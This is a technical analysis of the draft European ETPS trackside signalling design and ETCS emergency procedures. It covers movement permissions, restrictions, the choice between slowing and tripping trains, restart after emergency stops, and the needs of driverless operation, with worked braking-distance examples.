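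| Is the track clear to km 12.1? | Detectors read clear, no train extent or unresolved object | Pass |
| Does another permission conflict? | The nearest begins at km 12.4 | Pass |
| Is the paired fouling section at Point 4 free? | Nothing on the right-hand branch | Pass |
| Does every risk path end? | Point 7, on the right-hand branch, would divert a stray vehicle | Pass |
| Does a usage restriction forbid the movement? | None in the area | Pass |

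ETPS grants the permission, records it and sends the train an authority to km 12. It now rejects any request to move Point 4 or the bridge, because the train's path runs over them. It also rejects any request to move Point 7, which protects the train.

If the bridge is open instead, its section is no longer driveable and the first check fails. ETPS then refuses the request, even if the other five checks pass. It gives the Plan Execution System the reason and leaves the existing permission unchanged. The same rule appears in *Component Specification APS-SL* (2019), an early forerunner from two railway industry groups, EUG and EULYNX.

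A refusal is safe without any special reaction because the train keeps its existing authority to km 10 and brakes for it in the usual way. At 40 m/s it has to start slowing about 1,450 m before km 10, so the train is not delayed if the planner resolves the refusal before then. The Plan Execution System could have the bridge closed and repeat the request, or request a shorter movement that ends before the bridge.

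A lost data link has the same effect as an open bridge. If ETPS loses contact with the equipment that controls Point 4, it treats both ways through the points as undriveable, even though the blades probably haven't moved. It would refuse the request because it has no proof of their position.

### From grant to release

As the train advances, the Plan Execution System requests further extensions, and each goes through the same checks. Once an updated extent lets ETPS release the track behind the train, ETPS also drops the risk paths the train no longer needs. ETPS can also shorten a permission by removing track from its front end.

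ETPS has to make sure that the conditions for the grant still hold. For example, if Point 7 loses its position after the train has set off, ETPS searches further along the risk path for something else that would stop a stray vehicle. If it finds nothing, EU-Rail requires a "safety reaction" but does not specify which one.

One of EU-Rail's examples is less strict. ETPS has granted a train its permission because another train, under ETPS control, closes off the risk path. The second train then arrives, ends its session and becomes an unresolved object. Relying on such a parked vehicle would require a speed limit at the fouling section, but EU-Rail foresees no reaction for the permission already granted because it considers the combined risk acceptable. It mentions shortening the authority as an alternative. EU-Rail may well be right about the risk, since both events would have to coincide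 with a runaway, but it gives no figures. Without a reaction, a train can keep running under conditions that ETPS might not accept in a new request.

### When a restriction meets a granted permission

Usage restrictions let a railway change the limits quickly, without reissuing its track data. Most affect trains directly, by closing a track, lowering its speed limit or ruling out stops in an area. Others lock a set of points or limit who may command it, for example while a maintainer repairs it. ETPS enforces some restrictions itself by refusing permissions. It passes others, such as speed limits, to the train in the movement authority, and the on-board unit supervises them.

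These restrictions can be limited to one class of train, but if ETPS lacks the data to tell whether a train belongs to that class, the restriction applies to it. Restrictions must be active again after ETPS crashes and restarts. A closure can apply in one direction only. EU-Rail gives the example of a worker inspecting the track on foot, who can watch for trains coming from ahead but needs ETPS to block those from behind.

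A new restriction may affect track that ETPS has already given a train permission to use. ETPS then treats a request for the restriction differently from a demand. For a request, the existing permission takes priority, and ETPS creates the restriction only if every permission in the area already complies with it. If ETPS refuses, the traffic management system or the signaller can wait for the train to pass or seek a new permission for it that fits the restriction. This suits planned work, where waiting does no harm.

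In a dangerous situation, a demand makes ETPS create a restriction immediately, regardless of existing permissions, and reject any new permissions that would violate it. ETPS must then make existing permissions comply with the restriction. EU-Rail lists an emergency stop, a cooperative shortening of the movement authority and a new movement authority as possible ways to do this, but leaves the choice to later specifications. Demands normally come from an operator, though a certified detector could also trigger one that staff have prepared in advance.

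A restriction to 20 m/s (72 km/h) from km 11.2 would affect the train in the example, which is running at 40 m/s with authority to km 12. If the restriction is made as a request, it fails because the train has permission to go faster. If it is made as a demand, it takes effect in ETPS immediately, but the train still has to slow down. With its front at km 10, the train has 1,200 m to do so, and the service brake needs 1,120 m. With its front at km 10.4, the train would still be going 28 m/s (101 km/h) when it reached the restriction under the service brake, and only the emergency brake could slow it to 20 m/s in time.

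EU-Rail accounts for this gap by giving the restriction two states. It is "partially activated" while any train still holds a permission that conflicts with it. It becomes "fully activated" once no such permission remains and the signaller has made sure that no unresolved object violates it. The design therefore still depends on a person where ETPS can't identify a vehicle. Anyone about to step onto a closed track would need to know which state applies.

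### What changes without fixed routes

A conventional interlocking works with a list of routes, each running from one signal to another. Engineers decide in advance which points each route needs and which other routes it excludes. When a signaller or planning system requests a route, the interlocking itself moves the points and then locks the route, regardless of which train it is for. The Radio Block Centre has to work out which train should get the authority. Golebniak, Kemkemer and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic CS Major Design Decisions*, blame this step for making Radio Block Centres "overly complex". ETPS avoids it because each movement permission belongs to one train from the start.

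Railways with fixed routes usually also have fixed blocks, sections of track that only one train at a time may occupy. If a train's last axle is 100 m short of leaving a 1,500 m block, the next train must still stop before the block, 1,400 m behind. Under ETPS, a permission can end anywhere the safety rules allow, so the next train could stop little more than a risk buffer's length behind the first train's recorded extent.

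The same freedom makes the system harder to approve. An interlocking can only set the routes on its list, whereas ETPS will accept any movement that breaks no rule. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of two trains heading towards each other on a single track, which interlockings usually prevent. ETPS would stop their permissions from overlapping, so the trains would not collide, but they could end up face to face with neither able to go on. The planning systems would have to prevent that.

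Such a stand-off is more a nuisance than a danger. Harder cases arise where a fixed route excluded a movement for a safety reason that the general rules don't capture. Today that exclusion has SIL 4 assurance, but under the new design it could depend on software with only basic integrity. Chadwick and colleagues propose risk assessments to determine whether such software is good enough for this. They concede that dropping routes may make the safety case harder to achieve, since engineers can no longer present the system as a development of existing signalling.

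Engineers can check a table of routes before a line opens, but ETPS would derive the conditions for each movement from a map of the track while trains are running, and there are far too many possible movements to test one by one. Golebniak and colleagues therefore call for methods such as formal proof when a supplier combines ETPS with the data for a particular line. They expect authorities to approve the general logic once, leaving much less to validate at each site. The argument relies heavily on the map being accurate. If the map misplaces the boundary of a detection section, ETPS could apply every rule correctly and still release track too early.

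EU-Rail's 2026 draft lets an infrastructure manager load a fixed set of reserved paths, so that ETPS accepts only requests that match one of them, including the length of the buffer. This gives up some of the flexibility, but it restores a finite list that engineers can check and may make approval easier in countries whose authorities are used to such a list.

### How settled the design is

Europe's Rail's *Decision of the System Pillar Steering Group* (2025) adopted the concept as a direction for further work, after 18 experts had approved it and two had not. Railways can choose whether to use the resulting specifications. Some participants wanted separate standards for the interlocking and the Radio Block Centre, but most experts rejected this because it would rule out other ways of building the system. A supplier may still divide ETPS that way internally. The target is to have specifications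 good enough for pilot installations by 2027. Europe's Rail's *Task 2 Traffic CS* (2025) gives the same year for the ETPS and Plan Execution System requirements.

The 2026 draft is a step towards those specifications, with a notice on its cover that it should not be treated as final. It leaves level crossings, shunting, and most abnormal and degraded operation, such as running with failed equipment, for later. Many of the hardest safety decisions arise in those conditions.

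Fifteen of the 16 people asked to approve the opening chapter did so. The other, A.J. Meijer, objected that the document had become something like a specification and that there had been too little time to review it thoroughly. Christian Loeffler attached conditions to the chapters on side protection and movable track equipment. According to Loeffler, the team has analysed only points in detail and has not yet agreed whether ETPS must search for risk paths along the whole reserved path or only along the permission extent and risk buffer. Where the reserved path is longer, the narrower search would leave the sides of the remaining track unchecked until a later extension. The method is also less certain for the bridge in the worked example than for the points. Loeffler thinks it seems sound for bridges the system controls but questions it for bridges that only report their position.

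Youssef El Idrissi approved the chapter subject to a "subsequent safety demonstration of the retained architectural choices", a condition that concerns the whole design. El Idrissi named two of these choices, the freedom to run from anywhere to anywhere and the "black box" approach, in which the specification fixes what ETPS must do with each input and leaves the internal workings to the supplier. Suppliers' internal designs can therefore differ, and evidence about one won't apply to another. Europe's national safety authorities also have no common criteria for accepting such evidence, so a product that satisfies one authority may need further work to satisfy the next.

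## How the choice between slowing a train and stopping it is specified

When a signaller closes a track in an emergency, a train may already be heading there with a valid authority. The ETPS draft of May 2026 does not specify which order the trackside should then send. ETCS offers several, from a speed restriction to an immediate emergency stop. In April 2026, Europe's Rail released draft procedures for using these orders, which favour slowing trains over forcing every one into an emergency stop. The argument for slowing trains is good for most trains in a threatened area but poor for the few closest to the danger.

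### The orders ETCS provides

SUBSET-026, the main technical specification of ETCS, defines the orders to slow or stop a train. The ERTMS Users Group's *Overall ETCS* (2024), an engineering guideline from an industry association, explains how each order works and when to prefer it. The guideline covers version 3.6.0 of the specification but only parts of version 4.0.0, which ERA's *CCS TSI Appendix A* lists as mandatory, so some details may have changed.

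The mildest order is a temporary speed restriction, which the trackside can set as low as 0 km/h. It takes effect through an updated authority that leaves the end of authority unchanged. If the train is inside the restricted stretch or close to it, the on-board unit brakes. The train enters Trip only if it also passes the end of its authority. In Trip, the emergency brake stays on until the train has stopped and someone has completed a release procedure. The guideline recommends a 0 km/h restriction for people or animals along the track and for alarms about overheated axle bearings.

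The restriction has to be long enough for the train to finish braking within it, because a train that passes the far end may speed up again. At 40 m/s, the train in the earlier braking example needs 1,453 m to stop on the service brake, so with only that brake it would run through a 1 km restriction that began at the front of the train.

In a co-operative shortening, the trackside proposes a nearer end of authority, and the on-board unit accepts only if the train can still stop there. Otherwise, the train continues under its old authority without braking. Acceptance confirms that the train won't use the track beyond the new end, so the trackside can release that track without waiting for a timer. The guideline recommends co-operative shortening for changes of plan, and for stopping a train before a tunnel if it still has room to stop.

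The on-board unit has no such choice in an ordinary shortening. The trackside replaces the authority with a shorter one, and the on-board unit brakes if the train is already too close to the new end. If the train passes the new end, it goes into Trip. The guideline recommends an ordinary shortening when a detector finds an obstacle in a route further ahead.

A conditional emergency stop gives the train a stopping location. If the train has already passed that location, the on-board unit rejects the message and keeps the old authority. Otherwise the train must stop there, or at least try to. According to the guideline, this order doesn't guarantee that a train stops. One use is to check whether the right train received an authority.

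An unconditional emergency stop puts the train into Trip mode wherever it is. The emergency brake comes on immediately, and the train can't move again until the trackside revokes the order. ERA's *Emergency stop order*, the official definition for railway operations, defines the term as an order that brakes a train with maximum force to a standstill, which only the unconditional version always does.

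The on-board unit can reject even the unconditional stop order. ETCS messages give locations relative to a balise group, a set of transponders on the track that the train has passed. If the train has reported a valid position from a group that the Radio Block Centre doesn't recognise, and the Centre sends a stop order with the reference "unknown", the on-board unit rejects it. The ERTMS Users Group therefore recommends that the Centre never send the order in that form.

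The braking example shows how the orders differ. A train is running at 40 m/s on level track when the trackside orders it to stop before a point ahead. For simplicity, the example assumes that the on-board unit accepts a co-operative shortening whenever the service brake can stop the train in time.

| Order | Point 1,500 m ahead | Point 1,000 m ahead | Point 700 m ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative shortening | Accepted, service brake is enough | Rejected, train runs on | Rejected, train runs on |
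| 0 km/h restriction from that point | Service brake is enough | Emergency brake stops the train 213 m short | Train enters at 14 m/s and stops 87 m inside, without a trip |
| Ordinary shortening or conditional stop | Service brake is enough | Emergency brake stops the train 213 m short | Train passes the point at 14 m/s and trips |
| Unconditional stop | Train trips and stops 713 m short | Train trips and stops 213 m short | Train trips and passes the point at 14 m/s |

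At 1,000 m and 700 m, every order except the co-operative one stops the train in the same distance, because each applies the emergency brake. The orders differ in whether the train trips, which affects how hard it is to restart. At 1,500 m, the unconditional stop applies the emergency brake although the service brake would have been enough.

The co-operative request is risky at short range because, at 1,000 m, the trackside has about 5 s to receive the rejection and send a stronger order before even the emergency brake is too late. The guideline recommends an unconditional stop for a train that hasn't accepted or answered a conditional one, but it doesn't always specify which order to try first. For example, if a set of points ahead of a train stops reporting its position, the Radio Block Centre should try to stop the train before it reaches the points. The guideline lists a conditional stop,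 an unconditional stop and a co-operative shortening as example methods, although the last may leave the train running at full speed.

### Creating an emergency area

Someone may report children on the line "somewhere near the old bridge", which gives the signaller a rough area but no exact point. Europe's Rail's *Reducing Movement Permission by signaller action for an area* (2026) describes a procedure for such cases, where danger is imminent and the signalling can't deal with it automatically. Europe's Rail released it for a conference as a record of the current discussion, with no final decision. It has six main steps:

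1. The signaller draws a border around the emergency area on a screen, or selects a series of adjoining track sections.
2. The signaller chooses a target speed. The default is 0 km/h, but the railway can preset a low speed as an alternative.
3. The trackside activates the area, displays it to the signaller and makes an entry in an electronic log.
4. For each train in or approaching the area, the trackside calculates where the train should reach the target speed. It sends an updated authority, with a text message telling the driver to stop or slow down.
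5. The on-board unit begins to supervise the new speed and location. The driver acknowledges the message and brakes. If the driver reacts too slowly, the on-board unit brakes instead.
6. The signaller looks for affected trains that the system isn't supervising, and contacts their drivers to stop them or slow them down.

A train that leaves the area gets its original speed limit and end of authority back.

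The fourth step uses the train's reported speed and position and an assumed service-brake performance, which can vary by train category. Suppose the real service brake achieves 0.6 m/s² but the assumed value is 0.8. The calculated stopping distance is then 1,120 m, which is 333 m too short for the service brake, so the on-board unit applies the emergency brake. If the assumed value is 0.4 m/s² instead, the trackside allows 2,120 m, and the train may run 667 m further than necessary. Railways would have to choose between these errors, since assuming weaker brakes avoids the emergency braking but may let the train run closer to anyone on the track.

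### Five trains and one area

Europe's Rail distinguishes five positions, labelled T1 to T5, that a train can be in when the signaller activates the area. In the example below, the area runs from km 12 to km 14 with a target speed of 0 km/h. The example's positions are invented. Each moving train travels towards higher kilometre numbers at 40 m/s and uses the service brake from the earlier example.

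| Train | Position of its front | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| T1, approaching with enough room | km 10 | Stops at the border, km 12 |
| T2, approaching but too close | km 11.5 | Crosses the border at 34 m/s and stops near km 12.95 |
| T3, standing inside the area | km 12.5 | Stays where it is |
| T4, inside with enough room | km 12.2 | Stops near km 13.65 |
| T5, inside but near the far end | km 13 | Leaves the area at 23 m/s, then may return to its normal speed |

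T1 and T3 are the easy cases, because neither moves through the area. T5 never reaches the target speed inside the area. Letting it leave makes sense if the danger is behind it, but if the danger is near km 13.9, T5 passes it while braking. T2 enters the area at 122 km/h and covers almost a kilometre of it, although the signaller has ordered a stop.

Raising the target speed above zero can change whether a train is able to meet it. With a target of 20 m/s, the service brake needs 1,120 m, so the train at km 13 still leaves slightly too fast, at 23 m/s. It uses the same brake over the same distance as before. Choosing a lower target doesn't help a train that is already braking as hard as the procedure expects.

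### Whether to trip every train

The procedure counts as successful if every affected train slows down or stops and none trips. Europe's Rail argues that tripping trains adds no significant safety but causes much more disruption. A trip takes control away from the driver, who could otherwise avoid stopping somewhere unsuitable. It also wears the brakes, may damage a heavy freight train, and means that restarting takes more time and effort.

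The argument also depends on how many trains an emergency area affects. The area usually has to be larger than the actual danger, because nobody knows exactly where the danger is. If ten trains are inside and one is heading for children on the line, tripping all ten subjects the other nine to the harmful effects of tripping, though they were never going to reach the children. Europe's Rail judges that its approach reduces the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a common legal and engineering standard for safety. The draft gives no figures for brake wear, freight damage or recovery time, so readers cannot use it to check that balance.

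The claim about safety can be wrong for the tenth train. Suppose that train is T2 and the children are at km 12.5, 1,000 m ahead. Only the emergency brake would stop the train in time, with 213 m to spare. Nothing would prompt the trackside to order emergency braking, because it has no information on where in the area the children are and has set a target location that suits the service brake.

This example supports using the emergency brake, but not necessarily a trip. The on-board unit can apply the emergency brake to enforce a speed limit without putting the train into Trip, and the stopping distance is the same. A trip adds the certainty that nobody can release the brake before the train has stopped. This supports Europe's Rail's claim that a trip brings little extra safety over an enforced limit, but the claim is weaker if the enforced limit assumes gentle braking and the danger is close.

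The ERTMS Users Group prefers an unconditional stop in several situations, including when the system detects something unsafe in the section the train already occupies. It also prefers one when the train is moving in Staff Responsible mode, in which the train has no movement authority that the trackside could shorten.

The guideline also allows for an immediate stop when a train reports data that don't make sense, such as an unknown position, a position outside its route or an unexpected operating mode. In these cases the trackside can't calculate a sensible place for the train to slow down, but it can order an immediate stop without that calculation.

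When the danger is unclear, European operating rules require drivers to slow down but not necessarily stop. *Degraded situations (DEG)*, a chapter of ERA's handbook for ETCS drivers, requires drivers who hear a radio emergency call to assume that a dangerous situation exists, reduce speed immediately and "run on sight", which means going slowly enough to stop short of an obstacle. They continue until the signaller lifts the instruction or orders them to stop. Europe's Rail had planned a separate procedure to create an on-sight area for unconfirmed danger, but that work is on hold.

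Stopping can also be dangerous. Railways mark some stretches as non-stopping areas, and a train that stops in a tunnel during a fire is in more danger than one that gets out. The area procedure defaults to 0 km/h even if the area includes a non-stopping stretch. Europe's Rail lists this as an open question and suggests requiring a speed above zero there. That would let trains leave the non-stopping stretch, but would also keep them moving through an area that the signaller has just declared dangerous.

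### When the signaller knows the exact place

Europe's Rail's *Emergency shortening of MA for a specific location by the Signaller* (2026) is a companion procedure for one train and one location where the signaller knows there is danger. The warning may come from a driver, track staff, a weather service or a detector for avalanches, falling rocks or hot axles that doesn't act on the signalling directly.

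The signaller checks whether any supervised train is affected and, if so, picks a new stopping point between the front of the train and the danger. The point doesn't have to be at a signal or marker board. The trackside then moves the end of the train's authority to that point. The point should preferably not cause a trip or leave the train in a non-stopping area. If it is close to the train, the emergency brake may come on, and a train that passes it goes into Trip. This procedure accepts trips as a last resort, unlike the area procedure, which rules them out.

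Europe's Rail requires the signaller's screen to show each train's position, speed, direction and operating mode, and whether the track between the train and the danger is already locked for it. The list does not include the train's braking distance. A signaller would therefore have to estimate whether a train travelling at 40 m/s needs the emergency brake to stop within 1,200 m. It does, because the service brake needs 1,453 m. If the screen marked each train's service-brake and emergency-brake stopping distances on the track ahead of it, the signaller would not have to estimate them.

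Europe's Rail also wants the signaller to have as few commands as possible for withdrawing an authority, to prevent mistakes. ETCS has several orders with quite different effects, so if the signaller sees only one or two buttons, software has to choose which order to send. Neither procedure gives a rule for that choice.

Both procedures refer to a third, "Optimised Emergency Stop" (S2 T63 307), which would select the affected trains automatically. They describe only its scope, which is to combine incoming data about the danger and its location with the trains' position reports. To work for the trains in the table above, it would need to compare each train's distance from the danger with its two braking distances. It could then apply the emergency brake to T2 and slow the others gently, which would address most of the arguments for and against tripping. But it would need a reliable location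 for the danger, and the area procedure exists because signallers often don't have one.

### What the safety reviewers objected to

The area procedure lists comments from its safety review, all of which are still open. The reviewers proposed wording that would stop trains at the nearest place they can reach without triggering the emergency brake, which is close to what Europe's Rail intends. They did not ask for more trips. Their objections concern speed, duplication and whether anyone would know that the order had worked.

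The reviewers argue that when danger is imminent there may not be time to draw an area on a screen, and that a signaller under pressure may draw it wrongly. Drawing a careful border might take 10 s, in which a train at 40 m/s covers 400 m. That is more than the 213 m that separates T2 stopping short of the children from T2 not stopping in time. The reviewers suggest using areas that engineers prepare in advance. Europe's Rail already mentions this option, though its numbered steps describe only areas that the signaller defines at the time. Prepared areas would be quicker and easier to check, but they would often be larger than necessary and so affect more trains.

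The reviewers also question why the emergency procedure includes slowing trains, since a usage restriction can already do that. If an emergency area does it too, signallers have two commands for one function, and engineers may have to enter the same safety data in two subsystems, where the two sets could disagree. The reviewers propose using the emergency procedure only for stops. This would make each command's purpose clearer, but a signaller who wanted trains to pass a suspected danger slowly would have to use the restriction procedure, which would need to be as fast as the emergency procedure.

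In the most serious comment, a reviewer asks whether the signaller is responsible for making sure that every affected train has responded, for example when radio interference keeps the trackside from receiving confirmation. Under the procedure, the signaller must check that the area appears on the screen. This confirms that the trackside has activated it, but not that any train has received the new limit.

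The on-board unit runs a timer that restarts whenever any radio message arrives. A train could therefore miss an emergency message, receive a routine one a few seconds later and continue with its timer reset. As a partial remedy, the ERTMS Users Group guideline recommends that the Radio Block Centre send no routine messages until the train has acknowledged the emergency message or the shortened authority. The timer then runs out if no acknowledgement arrives.

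According to ERA, a national setting determines whether the train trips, applies the service brake or does nothing when the timer runs out. If the setting is to do nothing, holding back routine messages will not brake the train. Where the train does brake, a timer as long as Germany's 40 s is a useful backup for a distant danger but too long to help T2.

The reviewers also point out that the procedure gives no examples of the imminent dangers it is meant for, which makes it hard to judge whether its response is right. They ask how a signaller should recognise "unsupervised" trains. A train in Staff Responsible mode may still be in radio contact, but one whose ETCS unit is switched out of action receives nothing from the trackside, so its driver has to be called. Europe's Rail has not yet decided whether a text message is acceptable for a safety-related task.

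### What "severity" can mean

The severity of the danger seems a natural basis for choosing between slowing a train and stopping it, but "severity" can mean at least three things. One is the possible harm, which is greater for a landslide that could derail a passenger train than for a fallen branch. Another is the time left to act, which is shorter when the same landslide is 800 m ahead than when it is 5 km ahead. The third is confidence in the report, which is higher for two independent detectors than for one muffled phone call.

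Most of the rules depend on how much time is left, usually measured as distance. A co-operative shortening depends only on whether the train can still stop. A conditional stop applies a cruder version of the same test by checking whether the train has already passed the location. Positions T1 to T5 are defined by comparing the distance to a border with the braking distance. The ERTMS Users Group's preference for an unconditional stop when the unsafe element is in the train's own section is also based mainly on the time left.

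Which procedure applies depends on how certain the danger is. The area procedure covers only confirmed danger, and the procedure for unconfirmed danger is on hold. Under the rule for emergency calls, drivers must assume that the danger is real, but they may continue at low speed, which limits the disruption from a false alarm. An unconditional stop for a train that hasn't answered reflects doubt about whether the train received the order, though the danger itself may be certain.

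Possible harm plays the smallest part in the rules. Europe's Rail requires that the reaction be able to vary with the "criticality" of the danger and its location, and that any reduction in a train's authority match the actual risk, but it provides no scale for criticality or risk. In practice, the signaller judges the possible harm and either leaves the target at 0 km/h or chooses the low speed. The rules are more specific about the harm that stopping could cause to freight trains or to passengers left in a tunnel.

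Keeping possible harm, confidence in the report and braking margin separate matters most when they favour different responses. Suppose a single caller reports a lorry on the track 800 m ahead of a train travelling at 40 m/s. The possible harm is great, confidence is low, and the emergency brake would stop the train only 13 m short of the lorry. If the caller is right and the signaller first spends 5 s confirming the report, the train hits the lorry at about 21 m/s (76 km/h). If the lorry were reported 5 km ahead instead, the signaller would have almost a minute and a half to check before the train needed even the service brake.

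Under a sensible rule, the trackside would first calculate how long it can wait, and doubt about the report could delay the order only within that time. A rule based only on confidence would have the trackside wait in both cases, while one based only on possible harm would have it apply the emergency brake in both, although the train has plenty of room in the second. Neither procedure contains a rule that limits the delay to the time available, so the signaller has to decide.

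### What a driverless train would need

Both procedures rely on a signaller and a driver. The signaller receives the warning, decides how far the danger extends, chooses a speed or a stopping point and phones anyone the system can't reach. The driver reads the text message and brakes before the on-board unit intervenes. A driver can also see that the train is about to stop on a viaduct and let it roll a little further, if the limit allows.

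Some of this transfers easily to an automated train. ERA's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (2023) defines an Automatic Driving mode, in which ATO drives the train under full ETCS protection. ATO already keeps below the ETCS limits, so it could respond to a new limit faster than a person and without a text message. The safety reviewers' proposed wording explicitly covers trains in this mode.

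That mode alone doesn't make a train driverless. Under ERA's handbook, the driver is responsible for carrying out the procedures defined by the supplier and the train operator if ATO fails. A train with nobody on board would need an automatic fallback or a remote operator with the authority to take over. The trackside would need technical confirmation, in place of the driver's acknowledgement, that the train had received the new limit and begun to act on it. The train would also need data on non-stopping areas so that ATO could choose a suitable place to stop within the distance available.

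Running on sight is the hardest part to replace. A driverless train can't follow the rule for unclear danger unless a system detects obstacles early enough for it to stop. Without one, the train would have to stop or continue at low speed without reliable detection of what is ahead. Driverless trains also have no equivalent of the phone call to an unsupervised train. If the trackside can't reach an unsupervised driverless train by data radio, it needs either a separate stop command or an assurance that driverless trains never move without supervision.

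Removing the driver would also remove one of Europe's Rail's main reasons for avoiding trips, which is to leave control with the driver. Brake wear, freight damage and slow recovery would still be reasons to avoid them, and recovery could take much longer if someone has to travel to the train to release it. A driverless railway would therefore have more reason to avoid unnecessary trips, but it would also have more need of an emergency stop that works when the trackside system lacks exact information about what is happening.

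## What must happen before a stopped train moves again

A train that has only slowed down can speed up again as soon as the lower speed limit ends. A train that has tripped needs a release procedure and a new movement authority. If the trackside computer has restarted, it must locate every train before it lets any move. Published rules describe most of these steps, but they assign several to a driver. They also leave a gap that could let an automatic planner send a train back towards a danger that is still there.

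### After a correction

Under the Europe's Rail procedure, a train that leaves an emergency area gets its original limits back without anyone releasing it. The text message disappears from the driver's screen, and the train continues.

Of the five trains in the earlier example, only T5 gets out this way. The other four stop inside the area or at its border. When the area's target speed is 0 km/h, they can start again only after the signaller lifts the area or raises that speed. The procedure has steps for activating an area but none for lifting it, although one of its general requirements is a common process for automatically lifting unplanned restrictions.

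The ETPS draft from EU-Rail is more specific about usage restrictions, which can carry conditions for their own deletion. These conditions can include whether ETPS may delete the restriction alone or a signaller must do so, what a sensor must read first, and which other restriction must replace it. For example, a closure after a rockfall could stay in place until the rockfall detector reads clear, and then be replaced by a low speed limit. Normally the signaller makes sure the conditions hold, then asks ETPS to delete the restriction.

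A train with a shortened authority needs an extension. The procedure for a single dangerous location, also from Europe's Rail, ends when the train has stopped, before covering this extension. None of its steps closes the track beyond the new end of authority.

Suppose a caller reports a rock on the rails at km 11.5, and the signaller shortens a train's authority from km 12 to km 11. Unless somebody also changes the plan, the Plan Execution System still has to get the train to km 12, so it requests the track again. The points are set correctly, the axle counters show clear track and no other train has a permission there, so ETPS grants the train an authority that extends past the rock.

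The signaller could prevent this by demanding a closure at km 11.5. EU-Rail also describes a "manual operation" restriction, under which only a person can request movements in an area. The emergency procedure would be safer if it required one of these measures before anyone could extend the authority.

### After an emergency stop

A chapter of the ETCS driver's handbook, the European Railway Agency's *Trip / Post Trip (TR)*, describes how a driver restarts a train after a trip. Under radio-based ETCS, the sequence is as follows:

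1. The emergency brake brings the train to a standstill. The driver isn't responsible for the train's movement during this time, but must assume that there is danger and do whatever else could reduce it.
2. A flashing symbol appears, and the driver acknowledges it.
3. The on-board unit changes to Post Trip mode, releases its emergency brake command and displays the reason for the stop.
4. The driver reports to the signaller. To continue in the same direction, the driver needs a European Instruction 2, a standard form of permission to proceed after a trip. If the train is to stay where it is, the signaller issues European Instruction 3 instead.
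5. The driver selects "Start". The button works only if the train is standing in Post Trip mode with valid train data and a radio session, and has no pending emergency stop in its memory.
6. The Radio Block Centre sends a full movement authority or proposes a more restricted mode, such as running on sight, which the driver must acknowledge.

Even after the trip is acknowledged, the stop order stays in the on-board memory and the Start button stays disabled until the trackside revokes the order. The train still has no authority to move after the revocation, so one mistaken step is not enough to restart it. But these safeguards are less independent than they look if the same signaller gives the instruction and triggers the revocation, because a signaller who wrongly believes the danger has passed will do both.

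Post Trip mode also allows a train to reverse away from danger. The driver or the signaller can decide to do this in an emergency, such as smoke in a tunnel ahead. A national setting limits how far the train can reverse, and the on-board unit brakes if it goes further.

A train can trip while ATO is driving it in Automatic Driving mode, but the handbook's procedure still relies on a driver to release it. If nobody has opened the driver's desk, the only thing a person can do with the ETCS unit is switch it out of action. A driverless train would need something else to carry out the driver's steps. The last column of this table lists plausible substitutes, which the handbook does not specify.

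| Step | With a driver | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Detect standstill | On-board unit | On-board unit |
| Acknowledge the trip | Driver | Remote operator, or software after standstill |
| Hold the train once the emergency brake releases | Driver | Automatic holding brake |
| Report the train's condition | Driver | Remote operator using cameras and diagnostics |
| Permit the train to proceed | Signaller instructs driver | Signaller instructs remote operator, or sends a protected data message |
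| Revoke the stop order | Trackside | Trackside |
| Ask to start | Driver | Remote operator or ATO |
| Issue a new authority | Trackside | Trackside |
| Decide to reverse | Driver or signaller | Remote operator or signaller |

The trackside steps need no change. Holding the train is simple but essential, since on a 1% slope a train with no brakes applied could roll up to 5 m in the first ten seconds. Software could also easily acknowledge the trip, but a driver's acknowledgement shows that a person has noticed the stop and is dealing with it, and an automatic reply would not show this.

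The modes the handbook lists as following Post Trip include full supervision, running on sight and Staff Responsible, but not Automatic Driving. Someone or something would therefore have to take a driverless train through one of the other modes before it could return to automatic operation.

### When a train loses contact

A stopped train may also lose its radio connection, or its driver may end the session. After a set time without communication, ETPS replaces the train's record with an unresolved object, which keeps the track occupied and stores the train's identity. Each railway can set this time. If it is very short, the train must fully reconnect after even a brief gap in radio coverage, but if it is long, ETPS keeps using an old position.

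The last reported position is unreliable even for a train that was standing still. *ERTMS/ETCS Hybrid Train Detection* (ERTMS Users Group, 2026) explains that staff may have moved the train under manual procedures, or it may have moved without authorisation. Without detectors on the track, the trackside cannot locate the train reliably enough.

To reconnect, the train performs a "start of mission". The on-board unit opens a radio session and sends its train data and a position report, which ETPS uses to create a new record. ETPS initially keeps the unresolved object as well. In one of EU-Rail's examples, the position report doesn't confirm that the train is complete, so the new record covers only the stretch where the front of the train may be. That stretch is 24 m long for the 200 m train, given a possible error of 12 m either way. The unresolved object remains over the rest in case some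 wagons have come loose. ETPS deletes it once the train has received an authority and moved away, and the detectors show that the section is clear.

The new record has no movement permission, so the Plan Execution System has to request one. EU-Rail has not yet decided whether ETPS should create a record for a train that connects without a valid position.

A train loses its valid position if someone moves it while its ETCS unit is off, or if it has no device to detect such movement. *ERTMS Conference* (Europe's Rail, 2026), the web page for a workshop on operating rules, compares today's start of mission procedure with a proposed one. Today, the screen goes blank and then offers Staff Responsible mode. The driver phones the signaller, receives a formal instruction and drives to the first balise, which gives the train its position. Under the proposal, the screen shows "Wait" until the route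 is set and a text message then replaces the phone call, but a driver still takes the train to the balise.

A train with a valid position can skip that stage and start by running on sight, then move to full supervision. This makes movement detection more valuable on a driverless train, because there is nobody to drive it to a balise.

### After the trackside computer restarts

When a trackside system restarts with an empty list of trains, there may be no trains, or the system may have lost its record of them. It must treat the record as lost, because treating occupied track as clear could cause a collision, whereas the opposite error only causes delay.

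The delay can be long. According to the ERTMS Users Group, a trackside system without track-based detection has no information about the trains in its area after a restart, so staff have to sweep the whole area. A train sweeping 60 km of line at 40 km/h would take an hour and a half. If detectors showed that 50 km of that line was clear, sweeping the remaining 10 km would take 15 minutes.

A companion guideline, the ERTMS Users Group's *Hybrid Train Detection engineering* (2024), reflects this caution in its definitions. A section is "free" only when the trackside system can confirm that no train is there. It is "unknown" when no position report places a train in it but the system can't confirm that it is free. By these definitions, every section should be unknown after a restart until a detector or a sweep shows otherwise. The guideline advises railways to consider recovery from a Radio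 Block Centre shutdown when deciding how many detection sections to install. It says its advice comes from design and analysis, not from experience on lines in service.

Detectors can restore information about occupied track but not about usage restrictions. EU-Rail therefore requires ETPS to preserve restrictions through planned shutdowns and crashes, protect them from corruption and check that they still match the track data. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a restart after which speed restrictions were not loaded, although a screen showed that they were. A useful test after a restart would therefore check the limits in the messages that trains receive.

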